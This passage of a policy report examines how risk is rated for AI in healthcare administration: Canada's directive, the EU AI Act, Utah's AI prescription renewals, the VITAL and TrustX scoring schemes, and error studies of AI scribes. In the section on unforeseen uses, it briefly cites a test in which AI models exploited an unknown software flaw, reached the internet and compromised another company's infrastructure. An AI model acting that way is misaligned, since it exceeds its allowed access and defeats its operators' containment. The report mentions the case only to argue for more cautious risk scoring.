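|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide | At least one | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
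| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two | Treasury Board |

Staff training also becomes more demanding as the level rises. At Level II, the department must give staff documentation on how the system works. At Level III, staff must complete courses. At Level IV, the courses are recurring, and the department must be able to verify that staff have taken them.

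The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The earlier draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person must make the final decision at Level III and above. It proposed that a senior official approve every system, including those at the two lowest levels, where people would also check the system's quality and be able to override it. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides. Anyone who copies the scheme should take the wording from the amended directive.

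The questionnaire's total score can hide a severe effect. Questions about the impact on people, including how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, carry at most 52 of the 169 points. The question about the type of decision carries another 8, and the questions about data carry 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision, and nothing elsewhere, would reach only 36%, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a dangerous system can still have a modest total if its data is fairly harmless.

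Mitigation can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 88 risk points has 52% of the maximum and belongs in Level III. With the deduction it has about 44%, which puts it in Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the mitigation points are for consulting people and protecting their privacy, which are good things to do but don't make a wrong refusal of benefits easier to reverse.

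### What counts as a decision in Canada

Under the directive, a system's function also determines whether it needs a score. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not cover clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or chatbots that direct people to government websites. It covers triage if the machine has worked out the criteria, but not if the software only applies a legal rule that requires no judgment, such as one on age or province of residence.

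The directive applies to software that replaces or assists human judgment. According to the guide, this includes software that only summarises a client's file for an officer, who then decides whether the client is eligible for a programme. The directive also covers systems with fixed rules when those rules reflect somebody's judgment. A department could not avoid it by arguing that a screening questionnaire with a scoring table isn't AI, which was a possible gap in California's SB 903.

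### The EU's high-risk list and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act assigns most of its risk levels in advance. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and the courts. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it.

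Annex III lists particular uses within each area, including the triage of emergency patients but not the sorting of routine referrals. The clinic's referral software would therefore probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

Article 6(3) then takes some of the listed systems out again. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the Act's recitals illustrate:

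- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the language of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is checking whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading.
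- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

A listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their health or reliability, is always high-risk.

The four conditions classify tools by function, much like the Illinois categories of administrative and supplementary support. A company can check its product against them in advance, but, like the Illinois categories, they can let through tools that influence decisions. A tool that summarises a benefit claimant's file might count as preparatory in the EU, as long as it did not profile the claimant, whereas Canada's guide treats a very similar tool as part of the decision. If a busy official reads only the summary, an omission can change the outcome of the case.

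The requirement that a system not materially influence a decision is supposed to prevent this. But the provider applies this test before selling the system, when it can't see how officials will use the summaries. The provider must document its reasons for claiming an exemption and register the system. Authorities can re-examine the claim and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

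The Act's duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for high-risk products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and dropping the registration duty for exempt systems. An organisation planning around the Act should check the amended text for both the dates and the registration duty. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and other uses. Until companies have such examples, they have to decide largely by themselves what "narrow" and "preparatory" mean.

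### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further in allowing direct contact where it considers the risk low. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. The AI asks the patient clinical questions and checks for warning signs and drug interactions. If it finds no problem, it sends the order straight to a pharmacy, usually for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, according to Medical Economics (2026). If it is uncertain, it refers the case to a human clinician.

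A rule that restricted direct contact would probably forbid the Doctronic pilot, because the software talks to a patient about their health and then decides on treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes routine renewals as "administrative work". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says the AI can "legally participate in medical decision-making". The second description is more accurate. Calling the task administrative suggests that a communication-based rule would allow the pilot, when the real argument for it is about consequences.

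That argument depends largely on which drugs the pilot includes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, counts 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables. A human has already prescribed the drug, so the AI doesn't have to make the diagnosis. A risk assessment also has to include the harm to patients who run out of medicine because a renewal is refused or delayed. Still, a renewal can be dangerous if the patient's health has changed and the questions don't reveal it.

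Physicians check the first renewals before the AI may act alone, but accounts differ on how many. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a review of the first 250 patients before their prescriptions go out, then a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics both report 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fortune adds that 10% of later interactions are checked.

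If the 250 reviews were spread over all 192 drugs, they would average little more than one per drug, and a few common drugs would probably account for most of them. The AI could then start renewing a less common drug on its own before a physician had checked any renewals of it. With 250 reviews per class, the state would have much better evidence for each class, though it could still miss rare errors.

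Pharmacists provide a further check. Drug Topics (2026) reports that every AI-generated renewal must carry a label identifying it to the pharmacist. Healthesystems adds that pharmacists can refer any of these renewals to a Doctronic physician. Pharmacists can recognise some drug interactions, but they may not know what the patient told the AI.

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescription refill pilot. The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviewed each case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

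These results don't yet support letting the AI work alone. Physicians disagreed with about one in eleven of the renewals it recommended, and without review those prescriptions could have gone to the pharmacy. A disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error, since a doctor may only want a blood test first. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. To be useful, it should separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones and have some physicians judge cases without seeing the AI's answer.

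The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, also examines whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. It weighs the benefits of the record against the information that clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is reasonable because a clinic that rejects software for falling short of an ideal standard may leave patients with clinicians who also fall short of it. But if doctors also renew prescriptions with too little information, matching them wouldn't show that the AI is safe.

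Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk situations. That would need a fresh assessment because the AI would have to judge what was wrong with the patient, and renewals provide little evidence of how well it does that.

### VITAL turns the estimate into a formula

Some recent frameworks calculate a score for AI agents. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose one for drug development, the product of a collaboration between AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA. It starts with a base score, A, from 1 for retrieving information to 10 for a system that changes its own decision rules. Recommending an option scores 5 or 6, and carrying out pre-approved actions scores 7. The assessor multiplies this by three factors:

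R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Reversibility and transparency can each be 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher numbers for actions that are harder to undo or explain. Patient impact is 1 if there is no plausible effect on patients, 1.25 if it is indirect, 1.5 if the output affects who can join a trial, and 3 for direct patient care or a safety-critical action. A score below 5 is low risk, and risk becomes moderate at 5, high at 10, very high at 20 and critical at 35.

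Burugupalli and colleagues applied the formula to four uses, two of which are existing AstraZeneca systems. They then repeated the calculation with smaller multipliers to see whether the tiers would change.

| Use | Calculation | Tier | Tier with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Analysing disease and treatment data | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | Moderate |
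| Suggesting how to rescue slow recruitment | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | Moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | High |

Three of the four uses dropped a tier. The lowest- and highest-scoring uses kept their ranks, but the middle two swapped places. The multipliers are illustrative and do not come from data on errors or harm, so the decimal points make the method look more precise than it is. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend that each organisation set its own multipliers and thresholds. A company can then adapt the formula to its work, but it can also change the numbers if it dislikes a result.

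Multiplying factors can also produce an odd ranking when no single factor stands out. Suppose the clinic used the formula. Its reminder software carries out a pre-approved action, so it starts at 7. If the assessor treats a sent message as hard to reverse and sees no effect on patients, the score is 7 × 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 10.5, which is high risk. The referral software only recommends an order for the referrals, so it starts at 6. If the list is easy to change, partly explainable and has an indirect effect on patients, the score is 6 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 9.4, which is moderate risk. The clinic would then need more evidence for the reminder software than for the referral software.

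VITAL guards against this by placing any use that involves direct patient care in at least the very high tier, whatever the other numbers, and in the critical tier if the software also acts without approval. But an assessor who thinks of ranking referrals as office work may not recognise that it is direct patient care. The minimum tier is probably the most useful part of the framework for other rule-writers, as long as the rule lists the tasks that trigger it.

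The framework also scores a system before counting human review as a safeguard. Burugupalli and colleagues argue that review works only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For example, a reviewer who sees a plausible final ranking cannot tell that the software failed to retrieve one of the letters.

### TrustX lets one high score decide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids the averaging problem more directly. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people an error could affect. An agent goes in the top tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or has the highest of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe. In one example, a decision support tool averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated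 data.

This keeps a severe risk from disappearing in a total, as it can in Canada's questionnaire, but it also makes the tiers separate systems less well. An agent qualifies as low risk only if it scores 1 on all twelve dimensions. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues scored, four were high risk and none were low risk. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code was medium risk. An organisation with a lot of health data might find nearly all its software in the top tier, so the scheme would not help it decide how to divide its reviewers' time.

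Liu and colleagues' own scores also show how hard the rubric is to apply consistently. For authority to act, the rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". They describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, yet score them 1, the level for read-only or advisory tools. A 3 would have moved these agents from the medium tier to the top one.

### Disagreement between assessors

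Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. In VITAL, small differences in ratings have a large effect on the score. If one assessor rates all three factors 1 and another rates them 1.25, neither has made an obvious mistake, but the second score is almost twice the first, which is usually enough to change the tier.

Neither framework comes with evidence on how often independent assessors agree. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to measure this in a 12-to-18-month trial of three to five systems in at least two organisations. They also suggest changing a system's model, tools or human checks and asking assessors to score it again without telling them whether the change should matter. This would test whether scores respond to important changes and stay the same after trivial ones. Until such results exist, a tier is better evidence of how dangerous an assessor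 believes a task is than of how dangerous it actually is.

Before the trial, an organisation can check whether its staff agree on the tiers by having two people score the same dozen tasks separately. Where the tiers differ, it can rewrite the definition that caused the difference. Agreement wouldn't show that a score is right, because both people may share a blind spot about office work.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

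Each of these procedures rates a system for a described use. Canada requires a new assessment when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance does not require one, nor does retraining that has no significant effect on what the model can do. These triggers are clear, but they do not cover leakage through reuse, in which officers come to rely more heavily on the output of unchanged software.

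VITAL's base score is meant to account for some unplanned behaviour. It should reflect both what an agent's instructions permit and what the agent could plausibly do with its tools, passwords and network connections if its controls failed. The paper cites an internal OpenAI test in which models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and compromised infrastructure at another company, Hugging Face. A score based only on the permitted task would not have reflected this risk. Similarly, if the clinic's reminder tool has permission to edit the whole appointment system, it should be scored as a tool that edits appointments.

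### Organisations that rate themselves

The people who fill in these assessments often want the system to go ahead. In Canada, the department that plans to use a system answers the questions. If it doesn't know an answer, under the tool's instructions it must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has investigated less can receive a lower risk rating. A cautious rule would give an unknown answer the highest score until someone finds the answer.

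Outside experts must check the questionnaire answers before reviewing the rest of the system, and they should stop if they find discrepancies that could change its level. But Level I systems need no outside review, so a department that wrongly rates its system at Level I also avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake. Departments choose their reviewers and may pay them, although reviewers have to declare conflicts of interest. Publishing the answers helps somewhat, because journalists or affected people can challenge them. A private clinic that copied the questionnaire would have no such readers unless it published its scores too. It could do more by having an outsider check a random sample of the tasks it rated as low risk.

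## Note-taking and records: how documentation shapes decisions

A mistake in a clinical note can do harm long after the note is written, because people who were not at the consultation use it to choose drugs, send invitations and pay bills. A clinic that rates its own software would probably still put note-taking among its lowest risks, since an ambient scribe doesn't talk to patients and the therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada both let AI help with notes.

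### From speech to decision

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, yet one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. The study used no real patients, but in a clinic such a note might go through six steps:

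1. Speech: the patient answers the question, but the microphone does not pick up the words.
2. Transcript: speech recognition software turns the recording into text, with a gap where the answer should be.
3. Summary: a language model selects what seems relevant and fills the gap with an allergy.
4. Signed record: the clinician signs the draft without noticing, and the allergy enters the patient's record.
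5. Later clinician: a doctor who suspects a heart attack sees the allergy and withholds aspirin.
6. Insurer: the clinic turns the note into billing codes, and the insurer uses them to decide what to pay.

The error affects the patient's treatment when the later doctor withholds the drug, but signing the note is the last point when someone who heard the patient's answer can easily correct it. The insurer could also make a wrong decision. In another test consultation, the note listed a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to arrange it.

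AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. The scribes copied 55% and 60% of them into the note. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other all ten. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of spotting these.

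The recording also lacks whatever nobody said aloud. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 consultations from an AI scribe in everyday use. They estimate that clinicians added information that the recording did not support to over 45% of the notes they edited. All of the researchers have ties to Abridge, a company that makes scribes. The additions were not necessarily wrong, since a clinician may have seen a rash that nobody mentioned or known a recent test result. A scribe that filed its own notes would omit this information even if it made no mistakes.

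Summarising requires more judgement than transcribing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, while a record also requires deciding what to leave out. One scribe that Fox and colleagues tested kept a clinician's advice about gastroenteritis but dropped the diagnosis. In another note, a warning to make urgent contact after sudden weight gain became part of the routine booking instructions. The software added no medical opinion in either case, but these changes could lead a later reader to treat the patient differently.

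### How often the drafts are wrong

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read scripts from 11 real consultations aloud to two AI scribes and look for errors in the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate AI-drafted notes about their own patients during a pilot in the summer of 2024. Fox and colleagues used one AI model to suggest possible errors and a panel of models to reject any the panel could reasonably refute.

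| Study | Notes examined | Who judged the errors | Notes with at least one error or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 44 | Residents who had read the physician's part | 70% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Physicians who had seen the patients | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI models, with clinicians checking a sample | 31% |

The last two figures are close, but this may be a coincidence because the studies counted different things. Fox and colleagues measured how much the reviewer's standard matters by giving the same model the same possible errors, first with strict instructions and then with lenient ones. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained a confirmed error. A clinic comparing two products therefore has to apply one standard to both rather than rely on the rates the vendors advertise.

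A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the panel had confirmed, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also upheld every sampled error that the panel had refused to count, so the strict figure may be too low, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever someone flags for them. The results may also overstate errors in normal use, because the scribes had no access to patient records, which would usually supply a name and a date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

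A consequence-based scheme requires knowing how serious the errors are, and only the Davis physicians rated this for their own patients. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. About 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that scored 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Omissions appeared in 18% of drafts and invented information in 11.5%.

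The 31 physicians in the pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes in two months. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of these would have contained a potentially serious error before review. This is a rough estimate because the physicians had volunteered, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers asked for.

### What signing catches

Hospitals and vendors usually answer concerns about errors by saying that a clinician signs every note. Research on this has mostly measured how much clinicians edit, which is easier than measuring how many mistakes they miss. In the vendor's data on 960 notes from the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

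*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited AI draft notes. It classed 84.5% as moderate editors and 13.5% as heavy ones. The remaining four accepted their drafts almost unchanged.

An untouched note may be a good draft or one that nobody read, and a clinic can't tell which from the percentage of words edited. It could find out more by giving clinicians practice notes with known errors and counting how many they correct. The practice notes should include omissions, which Biro suggests are the hardest errors to spot because the clinician has to remember what is missing. Remembering gets harder after several more patients. In that study, omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's.

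Nevada's law requires professionals to review the accuracy of AI-generated session notes, but a note could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the patient's mention of suicide. A rule should also require the reviewer to check for missing information, preferably before seeing the next patient.

Drafts may also sound too certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it in the passages they replaced. If a clinician signs a draft without making such changes, the next reader may mistake a suspicion for a diagnosis.

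### The London screening case

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day, and they looked through his notes together. His full records contained a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps staff process incoming documents.

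The patient had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention this. Instead, it described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, listed drugs with their doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called the incident a one-off human error. A staff member had noticed the false summary and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble said the software only suggests a summary and codes, and that a person must review every document. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

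These explanations are compatible. The software invented the diagnoses, and the practice's system let one wrong click put them in the record. The reviewer had already found the problem, so more careful reading would not have helped. It would have been safer to keep the AI's version out of the record until the reviewer confirmed the corrected text.

The false record presumably led to the invitation, though Nolan could not confirm this. If so, this was leakage by reuse, because a summary drafted for the file was then used to help decide who needed screening. Apparently nobody reread the source document before the letter went out. A practice could require a clinician to confirm any new long-term diagnosis before it triggers an invitation or a prescription. This would take much less time than rechecking every summary.

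The harm in this case was small. The patient worried for an evening, and the nurse caught the mistake. A doctor treating him in an emergency might have taken the angina and the list of drugs more seriously. The NHS employee also warned that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise anything was wrong.

### The case for permitting scribes freely

A restrictive rule would reduce the benefits of AI scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month randomised trial of 238 physicians. Those given the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Microsoft's DAX Copilot reduced the time by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Burnout and workload scores suggested improvement with both products, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits,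 so regular users might benefit more. The physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using Abridge's scribe in one of three waves. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that it saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, after removing extreme values. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360.

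The Wisconsin team also had professional coders review 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, and score how well each note supported the diagnosis on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes that clinicians wrote themselves. At least in this respect, a scribe may give an insurer a better basis for its decision.

Studies without random assignment often show larger effects on burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians' enthusiasm for a new tool. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study in which the time savings were too small to explain the fall in burnout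 reported elsewhere. Clinicians in that study also saw half a patient more per week, so they probably spent some of the saved time on extra work.

The evidence on whether scribes save time is also inconsistent. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, but the results varied a lot and many of the studies had weak methods. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports low confidence that scribes save any time.

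Supporters can also point out that notes were imperfect before AI. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes existing intensive care records as prone to errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own comparison, which found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The AI notes were worse, but comparing them with a perfect record would overstate the difference.

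The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human clinicians on recordings of five standardised visits. Human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The recordings included some difficult conditions, which NEJM Clinician lists as accents, background noise and masks. The comparison may overstate the quality of the notes clinicians write in practice, because writing a note from a recording is easier than writing one after a full day of appointments.

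Some developers treat documentation as a safe place to start. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, study or use AI in US healthcare, many of whom saw documentation and billing as lower-stakes work. But the head of a healthcare AI company warned that letting software write patients' histories straight into permanent records would cause "terrible mistakes" and severely affect lives once it handled enough patients.

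The warning from the interviews is a prediction, not a count of injuries. It deserves some weight because it comes from someone whose company could benefit from looser rules. It also fits the Davis figures, in which a fairly low rate of serious errors still produces hundreds of dangerous drafts within two months. Clinicians in the trials could correct the scribes' drafts, so the results support letting AI draft notes freely but provide no evidence that it is safe for AI to file them without review.

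### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Regulators of medical devices have to decide which scribes they will regulate. In Britain, this depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by the product's instructions, labels and advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, gives nine examples. They include the following:

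| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from existing information for a clinician to review | No |
| Summarises a consultation, with marketing that says it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Summarises a consultation and offers to suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
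| Saves the note and orders tests without review | Yes |

A plain summariser becomes a medical device if its maker advertises it as a guide to diagnosis, even if the same software sold without that claim is not a device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against unintended outputs, such as invented information, but says these do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe that sometimes invents a diagnosis by mistake can therefore remain unregulated, but one designed to suggest diagnoses cannot, even if its suggestions are good.

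The British position on summaries seems to have relaxed. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, the lawyer Sinclair McAusland described earlier NHS guidance as treating scribes as medical devices when they produce summaries for a medical purpose. In 2025, Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics, told Nolan that summarising gives a product such a purpose, and that companies were rushing to register in a stricter class. The 2026 guidance classes a summary for a clinician to review as administrative, even if it is useful for treating the patient.

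In the NHS, the output of an AI scribe needs human review even if the scribe is not a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* leaves the legal classification to the MHRA, but it tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve all outputs before anyone acts on them. It also asks organisations to audit their notes regularly, with data they collect independently of the manufacturer. A clinic elsewhere could adopt both requirements without deciding whether its scribe is a medical device.

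Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) makes a similar distinction. A scribe is not a medical device if it only generates notes, summaries or letters, according to newsGP's *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries*. The law firm Barry Nilsson's *TGA focusses on digital scribes as medical devices* (2025) explains that it becomes one if it provides a diagnosis or recommends a treatment that the practitioner did not explicitly suggest.

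Some AI scribes already do more than take notes. newsGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes a TGA review in which users said that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond the clinician's own, though developers maintained that their products only summarised. According to the TGA, a supplier whose scribe counts as an unapproved device must stop supplying it until it is approved, remove the feature that proposes diagnoses or treatments, or find out whether the scribe qualifies for an exemption for decision support software.

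In the United States, the Cures Act excludes appointment software and some electronic patient record software from the definition of a medical device. One condition for record software is that it is not intended to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. A system that only stores notes easily meets this condition, but an AI scribe is harder to classify because choosing what belongs in a summary involves some interpretation.

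All three countries distinguish recording a clinician's conclusions from adding new ones. This distinction works reasonably well for suggested diagnoses, but it does little about omissions. A scribe that leaves out an allergy adds no conclusion, but it can still cause a dangerous prescription.

### How a new feature changes the answer

A clinic might buy an AI scribe that only summarises consultations, and staff might keep calling it note-taking software as updates add functions. The first update could remind clinicians to fill in missing details, such as a current medication, and the MHRA still treats such reminders as administrative. A second could add a button for suggested diagnoses, which would make the product a medical device in Britain. If a third let the software order tests by itself, it would be making treatment decisions without human review.

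The MHRA tells manufacturers to reassess their products with every change, and NHS England tells health organisations to review changes in functionality. Both checks rely on somebody noticing the change. Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors can update a scribe without notice and that hospitals have no control over this. During their trial, they looked for sudden shifts in usage and documentation measures over rolling two-week periods. This monitoring could detect that notes had become longer, but it might miss a new button that few people had pressed.

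New functions can also appear without an update. Many scribes accept typed instructions, and NHS England warns that a user may unintentionally get an output beyond the product's purpose. A doctor who asks the scribe to "add anything I missed" may want only a complete note but receive a suggested diagnosis. Suppliers on the NHS register must build in safeguards against this.

A clinic can test for such changes by keeping a small set of recorded practice consultations and running them through the scribe after each known update, and about once a month to catch updates the clinic didn't hear about. Staff would look in the notes for any diagnosis, test or treatment that nobody mentioned in the recording, and could also check whether important details were missing. The test should include the typed instructions that clinicians actually use.

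It would not detect when notes are reused for a new purpose, such as deciding whom to screen. Whoever proposes the new use would have to ask for a fresh assessment of the notes, including old ones that clinicians signed when nobody expected a decision to depend on them.

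## Scheduling, triage and claims: office work with serious consequences

A mistake in a clinical note does harm only if somebody later relies on it. Other office software directly affects how long patients wait, what care a clinic offers them and whether an insurer pays. Communication-based schemes usually allow AI to do this work. The Illinois therapy law and California's vetoed SB 903, as summarised in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis*, both count scheduling and processing insurance claims as administrative support. They cover therapists' offices, where processing a claim means sending it to the insurer, but at the insurer the same phrase could mean deciding whether to pay it.

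### Who gets the overbooked slots

When patients miss appointments, clinicians sit idle. Some clinics therefore overbook, giving two patients the same slot in the hope that only one will come. Machine learning can estimate each patient's chance of not showing up. Scheduling software then looks for the timetable that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the clinician's idle time and overtime.

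The most efficient timetable usually puts the patients most likely to miss appointments in or right after the overbooked slots. Suppose two patients share a slot, and whether one turns up doesn't affect whether the other does. If each has a 10% chance of missing the appointment, both will turn up 81% of the time, and one will have to wait. If each has a 40% chance, both will turn up only 36% of the time. Pairing patients with high scores therefore reduces waiting overall. But a patient with a high score who does turn up has a 60% chance of finding someone else there, while a patient with a low score probably has a slot to themselves.

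In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects different racial groups. They began with a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments, analysed the problem mathematically, and tested several scheduling methods on simulated and real data. With state-of-the-art scheduling, the Black patients in their data waited about 30% longer than the other patients.

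*New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that Black patients can wait 30% longer at doctors' offices and other health facilities. The study supports a narrower claim, because the figure depends on the data set and a clinic that overbooks less might have a smaller gap. The figure also refers to time in the waiting room, not the wait for an appointment. If other patients waited 20 minutes, Black patients would wait 26. The harm on any one visit is small, but it repeatedly affects the same group.

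This can happen even when the predictions are accurate and every booking is valid. Consequence-based schemes can therefore miss the problem too, because they usually rate tasks by how bad an error would be. The low consequence rating that Kandikatla and Radeljić gave to appointment software is plausible for a single wrong booking, but it doesn't account for a pattern across thousands of correct ones.

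Samorani and colleagues also looked for a remedy. Methods that left race out of the calculation could not make the schedule both efficient and fair. A method that included race minimised the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than that of all patients. This removed the disparity and was about as efficient as the standard method. To check its own software, a clinic would need to compare waiting times by race, and it should probably get legal advice before using race to assign appointments.

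No-show scores can also lead to leakage. A clinic might first use them to decide who gets an extra reminder, where a wrong score results in one unnecessary text message. If it later feeds the same scores into its booking system, they affect who waits, even though the prediction software hasn't changed.

### How a booking form becomes triage

A clinic's online booking form may ask patients why they want to be seen. Once the answers determine how soon a patient is seen or what kind of care they get, the form is being used for triage.

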